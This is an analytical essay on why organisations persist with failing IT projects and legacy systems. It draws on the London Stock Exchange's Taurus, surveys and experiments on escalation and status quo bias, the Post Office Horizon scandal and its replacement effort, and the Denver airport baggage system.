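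By mid-1991 the project was 100 percent behind schedule and had used up its whole budget. The Exchange reviewed it, but asked only how much more time and money it would need. The forward-looking rule also requires asking what the finished system would be worth, and the value of Taurus was falling. Its business case from 1989 and 1990 had assumed that share trading would keep growing, but trading had shrunk. The Exchange also had other ways to speed up settlement. After cancelling Taurus, it cut the settlement period from three weeks to five days while still using paper.

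Commitments outside the Exchange had grown in the meantime. The technical team built the outer parts of Taurus first and the central part last, so that banks and brokers could prepare their own systems in time. City firms spent an estimated £400 million on these preparations, compared with about £80 million by the Exchange itself. Because of the build order, the firms spent most of this money before anyone knew whether the central part would work. In *The Politics of Risk* (1996), Drummond argues that the balance of power between decision-makers ultimately determines which risks a project accepts. Formal risk analysis may even have made matters worse by giving people an illusion of control.

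The Exchange's chief executive, Peter Rawlins, examined the project in late 1992 and concluded that nobody had really planned it. According to an account Keil quotes, other senior figures were terrified when he told them they might have to stop, and they looked for reasons to go on. In early 1993, the team postponed testing again. The monitoring group then decided to act, and three days later, on March 11, the Exchange cancelled Taurus. Rawlins resigned. The day after the cancellation, Willcock (1993), in *City in 275m pounds computer fiasco*, put the City's losses at £275 million or more. Later estimates raised the figure to almost £500 million.

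Drummond's witnesses spoke after the collapse, when they had good reason to remember having doubts, and one of them said that most disasters look obvious in hindsight. Taurus might also have worked in the end, although Drummond thinks it needed at least another two years. But the dates and budgets don't depend on anyone's memory, and the project continued for well over a year after the 1991 review.

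### Is persistence mainly an individual bias?

Most experiments on sunk costs and self-justification involve one person making one decision, but a large IT project involves many people making decisions over several years. They may disagree about what counts as a good reason to continue.

Berente, Salge and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Project Escalation*, reanalyzed 15 published cases of large information systems projects with this in mind. They looked for what they call institutional logics, the standards that people in an organization accept as justifying a decision. Zulkey (2023), in *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational*, lists the four they found:

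- Economic logic concerns costs and returns.
- Innovation logic values being first, or modernizing an organization.
- Engineering logic relies on technical experts to make the project work.
- Managerial logic stresses rules, procedures and who has the right to decide.

Before approval, decision-makers mostly talked about innovation and return on investment. After approval, they paid more attention to costs, technical demands and managerial concerns. Outside scrutiny or a change of leadership could prompt them to reduce their commitment, and managerial concerns were especially prominent when they did.

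Denver, for example, planned a new airport in 1989 and opened it in 1995, a year and a half late and at three times the original budget. Nicholas Berente, who led the study, told Zulkey that the city wanted a next-generation airport and would pay whatever it took. Someone whose main goal is to have the most advanced airport would accept a cost overrun rather than see it as a sign of failure.

If Berente and colleagues are right, an organization can keep a failing project going even when each person involved has a reason that their colleagues would accept. This challenges the idea that people persist mainly because they reason badly. If so, training managers to ignore sunk costs would do little good. The change of logic after approval also helps explain why the original business case loses influence. Reviewers who deal with costs and technical problems may never check whether the expected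 benefits still exist, as happened at Taurus in 1991.

Berente and colleagues worked from cases that other researchers had written up as escalation, so they cannot show that people on successful projects justify their decisions differently. The reasons people give may also not be their real reasons. An executive who wants to avoid embarrassment can talk about innovation, and in a case study this will look the same as a sincere belief in innovation. If a decision counts as rational whenever some accepted standard supports it, very few decisions will count as irrational.

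The two explanations can both be true. Many experiments find a sunk-cost effect, but a person with that bias still has to persuade colleagues, and an accepted logic gives them a respectable argument. Timing can help distinguish a sincere standard from an excuse. A city's claim that it will pay any price for an advanced airport is more suspect if the city makes it only after the costs have tripled.

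Some of the persistence at Taurus is hard to fit into any of the four logics. Rawlins recalled the decision-makers telling one another, "Lets get the bloody thing done and behind us." That sounds much more like the completion effect than an argument about returns, innovation, engineering or proper procedure, and it suggests they had stopped asking what they would have once they finished.

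## Which causes best predict escalation

Experimenters usually study one or two causes of escalation at a time, in scenarios that differ from study to study, so the causes are hard to rank from their results. Keil and colleagues compared several causes in a single survey of real IT projects. The usual estimate of how often IT projects escalate also comes from this survey.

### The survey of auditors

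Keil and colleagues mailed questionnaires to 2,231 American information systems auditors and got 579 back, a response rate of 26 percent. They chose auditors because auditors see many projects and, unlike managers, have little to lose by admitting that one went wrong. However, about 5 percent of the respondents had managed the project they described, and 11 percent had worked on its development team.

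The researchers randomly sent each auditor one of two versions of a questionnaire. About 70 percent of the auditors were asked to pick a troubled project that had kept receiving time or money when it should have ended or changed course. The others were asked to pick a completed project that had gone so smoothly that they never thought anyone should stop it. The two versions were otherwise the same. Both listed behaviors, such as concealing bad news from top management, and the auditors marked which ones the person responsible for continuing the project had shown.

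### How often projects escalate, and how they end

The researchers based their frequency estimates on only the 361 auditors who had at least three years' experience and had worked with at least five projects. On average, these auditors said that 1.92 of their last five projects, or 38 percent, had escalated. They estimated the share at 30 percent for all the projects they had ever worked with and 38 percent for IT projects in general.

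The three figures are close, but they are not independent because the same people supplied all of them. The estimates may be too high if auditors see more than their share of troubled projects, or too low if organizations that employ auditors manage their projects better than most. The estimates also depend on the auditors having correctly judged that a project should have ended or changed course.

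No newer survey seems to have replaced these figures, which were already old when the article appeared in 2000. Keil and Joan Mann had presented some of the results in 1997, so the projects date from the mid-1990s or earlier. Larger datasets on cost overruns, such as the one Flyvbjerg and colleagues analyzed, can't provide an updated figure because they record what projects cost, not whether anyone should have stopped them. The 30 to 40 percent figure is good evidence that escalation was common in the 1990s, but weak evidence of how common it is today.

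Escalation lasted an average of 21 months, counting from when it began until somebody ended or redirected the project. In half of the cases it lasted 15 months or more, and in one it lasted 21 years. The escalated projects also turned out much worse than the smooth ones:

| Outcome | Escalated projects | Smooth projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed and successful | 23% | 84% |
| Abandoned before completion | 18% | 4% |
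| Over budget | 82% | 48% |
| Average overrun, if over budget | 156% | 18% |
| Late | 91% | 58% |
| Average delay, if late | 133% | 22% |

Much of this gap comes from the survey's design, since one group of auditors had to choose a troubled project and the other a smooth one. A few auditors in the second group seem to have ignored the instructions, because they described abandoned projects. The 55 escalated projects that succeeded (23 percent) are more informative, because an auditor had thought that each of them should end or change course. Some may have succeeded because managers eventually redirected them. In other cases, the managers may have been right to continue.

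### The odds ratios

Keil and colleagues used odds ratios to measure how strongly each cause was linked to escalation. The odds of an event are the chance it happens divided by the chance it does not. If 30 out of 100 projects without a given cause escalate, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. An odds ratio of 4.2 means the odds are 4.2 times as high when the cause is present. In this example, the odds rise to 1.8 and the chance of escalation rises from 30 to 64 percent. An odds ratio of 1 means the cause makes no difference.

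The third column of this table gives the 95 percent interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The last column is calculated from the published ratios.

| Cause | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Statements used | Odds ratio per statement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Completion effect | 21.3 | 8.1–53.8 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Information asymmetry (hiding or distorting bad news) | 7.3 | 2.5–21.1 | 3 | 1.9 |
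| Sunk-cost effect | 4.2 | 2.1–8.2 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Goal conflict (the manager's interests against the organization's) | 3.7 | 1.2–11.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Saving face | 3.6 | 1.5–8.4 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Private self-justification | 1.2 | 0.5–2.8 | 2 | 1.1 |

Private self-justification is the only cause for which the survey found no clear link to escalation, because its interval includes 1. The odds of escalation were 3.4 to 5.9 times as high for the largest projects as for the smallest, depending on which causes the researchers took into account.

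The completion effect had an odds ratio of 21.3, which means that the odds of escalation were about 21 times as high with it as without it. Keil and colleagues write that the effect increased the chances of escalation by 21 times, but the probability rises by less. If 30 percent of projects without the effect escalated, this ratio would imply that about 90 percent of those with it did, which is three times as many.

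Most of the apparent gap between the completion effect and sunk costs comes from the number of statements the researchers used to measure each cause. For the completion effect, they compared projects where the auditor had agreed with both of two statements with projects where the auditor had agreed with neither. For sunk costs, they used only one statement, that the decision-maker had referred to past investments as a reason to continue. In their model, each completion statement the auditor agreed with multiplies the odds of escalation by 4.6, only slightly more than the 4.2 for the sunk-cost statement.

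The completion effect was still better for telling escalated projects from smooth ones. Keil and colleagues tested each set of causes, combined with project size, on 80 projects they had set aside. Using the completion effect, they correctly identified 72 percent of the escalated projects and 81 percent of the smooth ones. Using sunk costs, they identified 83 percent of the escalated projects but only 38 percent of the smooth ones, and mistook the rest for escalated ones.

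In a typical set of 100 projects, 35 of which escalate, a test as accurate as the one based on the completion effect would flag about 25 of the 35 and about 12 of the other 65. The test would be useful for identifying projects to examine more closely, but far too unreliable to justify cancelling one.

### Why the ranking is uncertain

The researchers tested each theory in a separate model rather than all of them together, although the causes often occurred together. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated, the completion and sunk-cost measures correlated at 0.51, and saving face and information asymmetry at 0.50. When two causes usually appear together, testing one alone attributes some of the other's effect to it. The intervals are also wide. The interval for information asymmetry overlaps with all the others, so the data do not firmly establish even its second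 place.

The completion and sunk-cost measures overlapped in their wording too. Keil and colleagues dropped a second sunk-cost statement, "there was too much invested to quit," because auditors' answers to it followed the completion measure so closely. They kept "we have come too far to quit now" as a completion statement, although someone who says this may well be thinking of the money. Sunk costs may therefore account for some of the completion effect's high score.

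The auditors were also guessing at other people's motives, sometimes years later and already knowing how the project had ended. Only one auditor described each project, so nobody could check the answers against a colleague's. An auditor who remembers a project as a disaster may be quick to believe that its manager was selfish or secretive. The researchers looked for signs of this and found that auditors reported about half a dozen behaviors equally often for both kinds of project, so they did not simply attribute every fault to the projects that went badly. The pattern was also the same whether or not the auditors had been closely involved.

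The choice of comparison group is a larger problem, which these checks do not address. Ideally, a study of why people continue troubled projects would compare them with troubled projects that were stopped or redirected in time. The survey compared them with projects that had never been in serious trouble. On a smooth project, nobody has to argue that it is too late to quit and there is little bad news to hide, so auditors would rarely report the completion effect, the sunk-cost effect or information asymmetry, no matter what the people in charge were like.

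Other statements could be true of any project. An executive might look bad for abandoning a healthy project as well as a failing one. For private self-justification, the auditors marked whether the decision-maker had repeatedly expressed support for the project, and whether they had started it or been extensively involved. They reported repeated support for 86 percent of projects. The causes at the top of the table are mostly ones that are likely to become visible only in a troubled project, which may explain much of why they rank highest.

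Keil and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They write that the behaviors they used to measure private self-justification might be just as common on projects that do not escalate, and that their result is not evidence against the theory. They also consider the theories complementary and suggest that later researchers combine them.

The survey is better evidence of how to recognize escalation than of what causes it. If managers keep saying that a project has come too far to quit, the project is probably in trouble, whether or not that belief keeps it going.

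### The meta-analysis of experiments

In most escalation experiments, all participants learn about a troubled project and the researchers vary one pressure at a time, so the comparison is fairer than in the survey. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) used meta-analysis to compare the many causes proposed in more than 35 years of research, along with the theories behind them.

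*The psychology of project termination* concludes that a strong ego threat, meaning a threat to the decision-maker's self-image or reputation, is one of the most powerful causes of escalation. It also notes that researchers had studied sunk costs, self-justification and project completion in considerably more detail than the other causes, so estimates for the rest are likely to be less certain.

The prominence of ego threat seems to conflict with the survey, where saving face ranked near the bottom and private self-justification had no clear effect. The survey's comparison group may explain some of the difference. Ego threat also covers both protecting one's self-image and protecting one's reputation, which the survey separated.

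Experiments in *Pride before the fall* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2017) suggest that reputation is the more important of the two, at least for overconfident people. The researchers first measured overconfidence by asking 105 students in Amsterdam general knowledge questions. On average, the students were 57 percent confident in their answers but got only 46 percent right.

The students then considered an investment costing €1,000 whose expected return fell over three rounds from €1,300 to €1,030 and finally €860. They had met a small group beforehand and believed they would have to justify their decisions to it. In the last round, when investing meant an expected loss, the more confident students were more willing to continue.

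In a second experiment, 121 students made a decision like the one in Staw's study, but in private. The more confident students put less money into the failing division. The two experiments used different tasks, so the audience might not have caused the reversal. Ronay and colleagues therefore tested the audience's effect in two more experiments, with 108 and 380 participants. Across all four experiments, overconfidence was associated with more escalation in public but not in private.

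This fits the survey's finding that saving face, but not private self-justification, was linked to escalation. But Dorison and colleagues found that people were no more likely to continue when an observer would see their decision. An audience may mainly influence people who think highly of their own judgment.

### Responsibility without self-justification

A recent repeat of Staw's experiment makes it less likely that self-justification is what drives people who made the original decision. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 400 American adults divided $20 million between the same two divisions. These are the average amounts, in millions of dollars, that they gave to the division that had received the earlier investment:

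| Earlier results | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Bad | 8.4 | 7.0 |

In a repeat of Staw's experiment, people gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves, as his theory predicts. But they did so after good results as well as bad ones, and the difference was larger after good results. People responsible for the first choice gave about $3 million less after bad results than after good ones, whereas in Staw's experiment they had given more.

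People would behave like this if they simply believed in the division they had picked. If they were trying to justify a mistake, they should have favored it most strongly after bad results. After bad results, having made the first choice raised the amount by about 0.3 standard deviations, less than the average sunk-cost effect of 0.44 that Roth and colleagues found for project decisions. The same researchers also repeated a 2007 study in which responsibility and possible regret had increased escalation, but they did not find the effect.

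### Escalation outside the laboratory

In 2017 Sleesman and three colleagues published a second review, on how escalation depends on its setting. It included studies of entrepreneurs with failing businesses, government agencies funding poorly performing programs, and climbers on Mount Everest deciding whether to go on in bad weather. According to Sleesman in *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, one factor, positivity, appeared consistently across these settings.

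In one study, an English hospital continued unsafe practices for more than a decade despite patients' complaints, rising death rates and outside investigations. Its culture strongly emphasized optimism, and staff focused on positive feedback and dismissed evidence of mistakes. Other studies found that managers supported a chief executive's failing strategy because they were afraid to disagree openly, while outside analysts praised the executive for being bold. Entrepreneurs tended to persist when they saw the business as part of themselves.

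Optimism is not among the causes in the auditors' survey, but it fits the Taurus project, where the technical team could not believe that the system would fail. It is hard to say how strong a cause optimism is, since researchers wrote about the hospital because things had gone badly wrong there, and plenty of successful organizations are optimistic too. The entrepreneurs' sense of identity is easier to connect with the other evidence, because giving up a business that feels like part of oneself is a severe ego threat.

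### Where experiments and field evidence agree

The experiments and the survey agree most on the completion effect. Experimenters found it consistently, and auditors surveyed about real projects also reported it. The survey shows that the effect is not limited to students reading scenarios, and the experiments make up for its poor comparison group.

The survey results are also consistent with Harrison and Harrell's experiments on private information and career penalties. Auditors found hidden bad news and conflicts of interest more often on escalated projects. The survey cannot show that hiding bad news kept these projects going, because people on failing projects have more to hide, but the experiments suggest that it can have this effect.

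Sunk costs are, on average, positively associated with escalation in both kinds of study, but how much they matter after accounting for a project's progress is less clear. The survey cannot resolve this because its measures overlap, and the experiments' results conflict, so the best evidence is Guenzel's study of completed takeovers.

The evidence is most divided on self-justification. The meta-analysis ranks ego threat among the strongest causes, but the closest repeats of Staw's experiment give self-justification little support, and the survey found no effect of the private kind. The question is still open partly because, as *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out, researchers have run almost no experiments on responsibility in which participants' decisions had real consequences.

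## Why organizations keep systems that no longer serve them

A failing project needs fresh approval to continue, whereas an incumbent system stays in use unless somebody acts to remove it. Its cost arrives as an ordinary bill for support and maintenance, and nobody has to argue that it is worth keeping. (An order from the top can reverse this, as in the Pentagon's removal of the AI model Claude, which a later section covers.)

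To explain why organizations keep such systems, researchers have looked at people's preference for leaving things as they are. The completion effect cannot explain it, because the organizations finished installing the systems years ago.

### Status quo bias

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias in 1988. In one of their experiments, people imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among four investments. Some inherited cash. Others inherited a portfolio already invested mostly in one of the four, and learned that moving the money would cost almost nothing. People were more likely to choose an investment if they already held it.

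Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in health insurance at Harvard, where new employees chose recently introduced plans more often than longer-serving colleagues did. This evidence is more realistic but harder to interpret, because changing plans can mean changing doctors, which is a real drawback.

The laboratory result has held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports two experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants, that repeated four of the original questions. The bias appeared in the questions about dividing a budget, choosing investments and choosing a college job, but did not clearly appear in the one about the color of a car.

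*The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) attributes status quo bias to loss aversion. Switching means giving something up, and in prospect theory losses weigh more than gains. *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006) offers a simpler explanation, that people without a clear preference just stay where they are. If inertia is the cause, people may switch as soon as something forces them to choose, but those who dread the losses may study the options carefully and still refuse.

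People also tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting, an effect called omission bias. In a 1990 experiment by psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, people considered a vaccine that could kill some children but would prevent a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000. Many refused the vaccine unless its risk of death was well below the disease's. If an executive switches off a faulty system and operations halt, the executive has obviously caused the trouble. People are more likely to blame the software if the executive leaves it on and it keeps making errors.

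### What holds users and managers back

Hee-Woong Kim and Atreyi Kankanhalli applied these ideas to IT in 2009. They surveyed about 200 employees whose company was about to introduce a new enterprise system. Employees who expected higher switching costs were more inclined to resist the system, while those who saw more value in it or expected more help from the organization were less inclined to resist. Employees' confidence in their ability to cope and their colleagues' favorable opinions also reduced resistance, mainly by lowering the switching costs employees expected.

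In 2012 Greta Polites and Elena Karahanna surveyed university students who collaborated by emailing files to one another and could have used Google Docs instead. Students with a stronger email habit, and those who expected switching to take more effort, showed more inertia. Those with more inertia thought less of Google Docs and were less willing to use it. If this is right, people may rate a new system poorly partly because they are used to the old one, and an organization that asks them to compare the two will get a biased answer.

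Both studies concern users, who rarely decide whether their organization keeps a system. For *An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions* (2011), Brent Furneaux and Michael Wade surveyed senior IT managers, who do make that decision. The managers were more likely to intend to replace a system if it could not do what the organization needed, if support for it was hard to get, or if it was poorly integrated with other technology. Money already invested in the system did not significantly weaken that intention, although the managers Furneaux and Wade had interviewed beforehand expected it to.

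A 2017 survey of 112 senior IT managers suggests that past investment in a system discourages replacement indirectly, by making replacement seem riskier. Managers saw more risk where the organization had invested more in the system and where the system was more complex, and those who saw more risk were less inclined to attempt replacement. Some of what looks like a sunk-cost effect may therefore be a reasonable worry, because each year's additions to a system increase what a replacement has to reproduce.

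All of these surveys measured what people said they intended to do. They also measured causes and intentions at the same time, so someone who had already decided to keep a system may have exaggerated the risk of replacing it. None of Furneaux and Wade's three reasons for replacing a system is a direct measure of harm to people outside the organization, though a system that suits its owner well can do them a great deal of harm.

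### Real switching costs and biased estimates

Keeping a poor system can be the right decision. Suppose a company could install a replacement for $20 million, with a 70 percent chance that it works. If it works, it will save the company $5 million a year for ten years, and if not it will save nothing. Under the forward-looking rule, switching now is worth

0.7 × 50 − 20 = +15

But suppose another company is installing the same product and will know within a year whether it works. If the first company waits, it loses a year of savings but avoids spending $20 million on a product that fails:

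0.7 × (45 − 20) = +17.5

Waiting is better because it has option value, meaning the company can decide once it knows more. If it will know no more in a year than it does now, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 45 − 20 = +11.5. A manager who recommends waiting should be able to say what the company will learn by then.

Now suppose the old system also does $5 million of harm a year to the company's customers, and a working replacement would end that harm. With the harm included, switching now is worth $50 million and waiting is worth $49 million, so the company should switch now. But it will wait if it counts only its own costs.

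The estimate of the switching cost can be biased. A manager who put it at $50 million instead of $20 million would keep the old system even after the product had proved itself elsewhere, because only $45 million of savings would remain. People who dislike change have a reason to accept a high estimate, and the organization will never discover the mistake if it does not switch. The estimate is easier to check if it is broken down into retraining, moving data and running two systems at once, and it can be compared with bids from suppliers.

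### How the Post Office defended Horizon

Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, grew out of a project that the British government had scaled back. In 1996 the government hired ICL, a computer company that Fujitsu controlled, to computerize post office counters and to pay welfare benefits by card. The card fell badly behind schedule, and in 1999 ministers dropped it and kept the rest. That counts as de-escalation, but the smaller system still had serious faults.

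Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing from a branch when it was not. The Post Office held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, liable for these shortfalls, and many covered them with their own money. Others were prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting, usually by the Post Office itself. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence.

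One fault in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, caused false shortfalls for years before Fujitsu fixed it in 2006. Staff named it after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. In 2010 another fault hid discrepancies in the accounts of about 60 branches. According to meeting notes, Post Office and Fujitsu staff worried that publicity about the fault would make branches lose confidence in Horizon and could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed the figures.

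In 2013 outside investigators reported defects in Horizon, and a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had not told the courts about known faults. Prosecutions soon dried up, but the Post Office went on insisting that the system was sound. In March 2015 it disbanded a working group on the problem the day before a potentially damaging report, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued?*

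The Post Office then fought 555 subpostmasters in the High Court and settled for £57.75 million in December 2019. Days later the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 had not been "remotely robust," and that its successor also contained faults that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

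The first volume of the public inquiry's report, which its chair, Wyn Williams, published in July 2025, puts the number of people convicted on Horizon evidence at about 1,000, and notes that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Williams concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the early version could make errors. The organization nevertheless maintained that its data was always accurate. (That volume deals mainly with the human cost and compensation. The UK Government's *Government response* (2026), on the future of the Post Office, puts off decisions about its ownership and governance until the final report.)

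*Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that by October 2026 compensation had passed £1.7 billion and 87 percent of claims had been settled. A new system would have prevented most of this harm only if it had arrived very early. The Post Office could have prevented much of it even while keeping Horizon, by not treating the system's figures as proof of theft.

### The replacement that ran into trouble

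The Post Office had considered replacing Horizon before the court case. Computer Weekly's timeline includes a June 2015 report that it was looking to replace the system with one from IBM, and another from a year later in which the Post Office's chairman spoke of "considerable risk" in changing. Similar concerns held back the managers in Furneaux and Wade's second survey.

After the court case, the Post Office began two projects. One was to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centers in Belfast to Amazon's cloud service. In April 2022 the chief executive, Nick Read, expected to finish the move within the financial year, but by November 2023 the Post Office had given up because it could not solve the technical problems at a reasonable cost. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the Post Office committed another £36 million to Fujitsu, partly to shore up the data centers it had meant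 to leave.

New Branch IT was the Post Office's in-house replacement for Horizon. Its budget grew from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and its schedule slipped by up to five years. In June 2023, somebody who appears to have worked on the project wrote anonymously to the Post Office's chair, Henry Staunton. According to the letter, people at different levels of the business knew the project was a disaster, the chief information officer was open about misleading the board on dates and costs, and anyone who asked questions got a reputation as a troublemaker. Staunton told the inquiry that the board learned only after this letter that the budget had risen from over £300 million to over £800 million.

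If the letter was accurate, staff knew the project was in trouble at least four months before October 2023, when the Post Office says significant delays became apparent.

When the Post Office asked for nearly £1 billion more, the Treasury insisted on a review by the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, the government's project experts. By May 2024 the reviewers had rated the project red, their worst rating, and judged it unachievable as it stood. Two months later Chris Brocklesby, the executive in charge of technology and transformation, told the board that the reviewers "were not system building experts," and that the Post Office could act on only two of their seven recommendations. Experiments on the deaf effect have found the same tendency to dismiss a warning because of who gave it.

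In a second review, the consultancy Public Digital concluded that adding ever more resources would not solve the project's problems. It said that a plan to expand the team from 327 people to 526 by March 2025 was unachievable. In *Overall reports*, its internal summary of the two reviews, the Post Office acknowledged the red rating and tough criticism, but took both reviews to mean that it should push on with improvements.

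Soon afterwards, on November 7, 2024, the Post Office board agreed on a new approach, and the Post Office and the government made the final decision on January 21, 2025, according to Post Office's *Freedom of Information Request* (2025). The project had continued for 19 months after the anonymous letter gave a clear warning, close to the 21-month average in Keil and colleagues' survey of auditors. The project faced outside review because it needed new money, while Horizon needed only another year's contract and faced no comparable test.

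### The contract extensions

The original contract with Fujitsu dates from July 1999. In the notices it published from 2021 onwards, the Post Office gave a different reason for each extension:

| Year | New end date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | March 2024 | To prepare a transfer to new suppliers |
| 2023 | March 2025 | The move to the cloud had failed |
| 2024 | March 2026 | New Branch IT was late |
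| 2025 | March 2027 | The Post Office was still hiring another company to run Horizon |

The Post Office faced real costs in replacing Horizon, which it describes as five systems in one, written in outdated programming languages. Its branches, more than 11,000 of them, could not have opened without some system. Changing supplier would also have meant moving data and paying for two systems at once. The Post Office was right to include these expenses in its decision because it had not yet spent the money, although it calls them "sunk costs."

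The Post Office's estimate of how hard it would be to leave is less convincing. In a November 2025 notice, it repeated its earlier claim that it could not simply hand Horizon over to another supplier, but also said it had been looking for one since the summer. In June 2026 it signed a contract with the consulting firm Accenture to run Horizon. The obstacle was evidently time, and the Post Office could have started earlier. In mid-2024, with less than a year of the contract left, Walton, who ran Fujitsu's Post Office account, complained that the Post Office was concentrating on getting an extension rather than planning its exit.

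Each extension also looked small because the Post Office, to comply with procurement rules, compared it with the contract's original value of £846.7 million. On that basis, the last two extensions added 7.4 percent and 4.8 percent. Meanwhile, the contract's total value, including inflation, reached £2.479 billion.

A contract term can stay in force long after it is needed because nobody removes it. Fujitsu's contract with the Post Office still required the company to support prosecutions until the extension agreed in November 2024, about a decade after the Post Office had stopped bringing them.

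### The position in late 2026

The Post Office now plans to stop using Fujitsu before it replaces Horizon. Accenture will take over running the existing system and build the back end of the new one. The Post Office had expected to pay £492 million for the two main contracts, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. By August 2026 it had signed up the software company OneView Commerce to supply the system staff will use at the counter, but was still working out a timetable, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*.

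The Post Office has since agreed on a handover from Fujitsu in summer 2027. The current contract ends in March, so this requires another extension, as the Post Office had warned it might. The plan may still work, and buying established software addresses one of Public Digital's criticisms of New Branch IT. But branches will keep using Horizon, so ending the Fujitsu contract will not by itself correct any accounts. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that the system was still producing discrepancies six years after the court case.

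### Escalation, legal exposure and misconduct

New Branch IT fits the research on escalation best. Staff knew about the problems before the board did, executives played down an outside review, and the proposed remedy was to add more people. The evidence for a sunk-cost effect is weaker, because nobody at the July 2024 meeting is known to have argued that the Post Office had spent too much to stop.

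The defense of Horizon also meets the definition of escalation, but legal exposure explains much of it better than any bias does. Once the Post Office had used Horizon's figures to convict people, admitting that the figures were unreliable would have called those convictions into question and invited compensation claims. Each further conviction made the admission more expensive. Self-justification cannot be the whole explanation, because executives who had inherited the liability, but had not chosen the system or brought the early prosecutions, also defended Horizon.

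Legal exposure gives people a motive to stay silent but does not excuse them. Training in better decision-making would not have prevented the withholding of known faults from a court, because that is not a sunk-cost error. Police are investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice, and at the end of November 2026 they said they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. Some employees may have sincerely believed in the system, a possibility that Williams's phrase "should have known" allows for. People who heard that every shortfall was theft may have taken each guilty plea as more evidence that Horizon worked.

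Status quo bias does not easily explain the Post Office's efforts to protect Horizon in court, which took years of deliberate work. It better explains why the Post Office did not start a replacement before 2019, when it could have, although the legal motive applied then too, since replacing the system might have looked like an admission. Unlike the users in the studies of habit, the subpostmasters were not attached to the old system and had been trying to get rid of it for years.

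Real switching costs are enough to explain the 2024 extension, because the branches had no other system they could use by March 2025. Taken alone, that decision deserves little criticism. The costly mistake was repeatedly letting the contract run down without a replacement ready, which left renewal as the only reasonable choice each time.

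## How failing projects are stopped

The Post Office abandoned New Branch IT months after its outside reviewers judged the project unachievable. Such delays are common because people who know a project is failing still have to find an alternative and persuade others to accept it. In *De-escalating information technology projects*, Montealegre and Keil (2000) divide the process into four phases: recognizing the problem, re-examining the course of action, searching for an alternative, and carrying out an exit. They based these phases on a study of the baggage system at Denver's new airport.

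### The Denver baggage system

Denver originally planned to move bags at the airport with ordinary tugs and carts. In 1990 two consulting firms warned that there was too little time to build an automated system for the whole airport before the planned opening in October 1993. The city dropped the tugs and carts for an automated system in July 1991, according to *Denver International Airport* (1995), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits public spending for Congress. The city's aviation director wanted one system for all three concourses, and baggage experts at United and American Airlines said it could be ready in time. In May 1992 the city gave BAE Automated Systems a $195.6 million contract.

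The city took more than a year to recognize the problem. In May 1993 a city engineer noted that BAE had not started the software for a key system for routing the baggage carts. By February 1994 the city had postponed the opening three times, each time by only two or three months. The first large-scale test failed that month. In April the city invited reporters to another test, where they saw piles of clothes and other belongings under the tracks. "A failure? Yeah, maybe," a BAE vice president said of a test that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baggage Snafu May Mar Denver Airport Opening*. In May Denver's mayor, Wellington Webb, postponed the opening indefinitely. *Cutting Your Losses*, which summarizes the study, attributes this first phase to the failed tests and to pressure from the press and federal investigators.

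Webb at first stayed committed to the system and said the airport would not open until it worked, but the cost of waiting changed his mind. Payments on the airport's debt had begun in January 1994, and the city was paying for two airports with the income from the old one. *Cutting Your Losses* puts the cost of delay at $1 million a day, while GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994) gives a deficit of $18 million to $19 million a month, or about $0.6 million a day. These losses made opening the airport more urgent than finishing the baggage system.

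The search for an alternative began in May, when the city hired the baggage consultants Logplan. Logplan recommended testing the automated system in smaller pieces and building a conventional one to use in the meantime. The city took this advice in the summer, returning to something close to its own 1990 plan, but now with an outside expert's support.

The exit was harder because Webb had not prepared the airlines for it. United tried to block the plan. It expected to need 600 more baggage workers, and thought bags might take up to 50 minutes to reach its farthest gates instead of the 20 promised for the automated system. In September 1994 the city agreed that United could work directly with BAE on a simpler automated system for its own concourse. Each line would carry 30 bags a minute instead of 65.

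City officials blamed BAE for the trouble and called the tugs and carts temporary. This spared them from admitting that the airport-wide system had been a mistake. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late, and the automated system handled only some of United's bags.

GAO estimated that the delay would cost the airport and the airlines about $360 million. This included an operating deficit of $80 million in the first half of 1994 and a projected $150 million from July until the opening. Nearly two-thirds of the deficit built up while the city was building the alternative it had already chosen. The conventional system cost an estimated $63 million, and the changes to the automated one another $35 million. A working backup would have avoided much of this expense. Westword's *Crash and Carry* had pointed out early in 1994 that the city had no backup.

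### The same phases at Taurus

*Cutting Your Losses* finds the same four phases in the cancellation of Taurus, the London Stock Exchange's settlement system. In autumn 1992 the chief executive, Peter Rawlins, refused to pay for 18 more consultants and hired Andersen Consulting to examine the project. Andersen reported that Taurus needed another three years.

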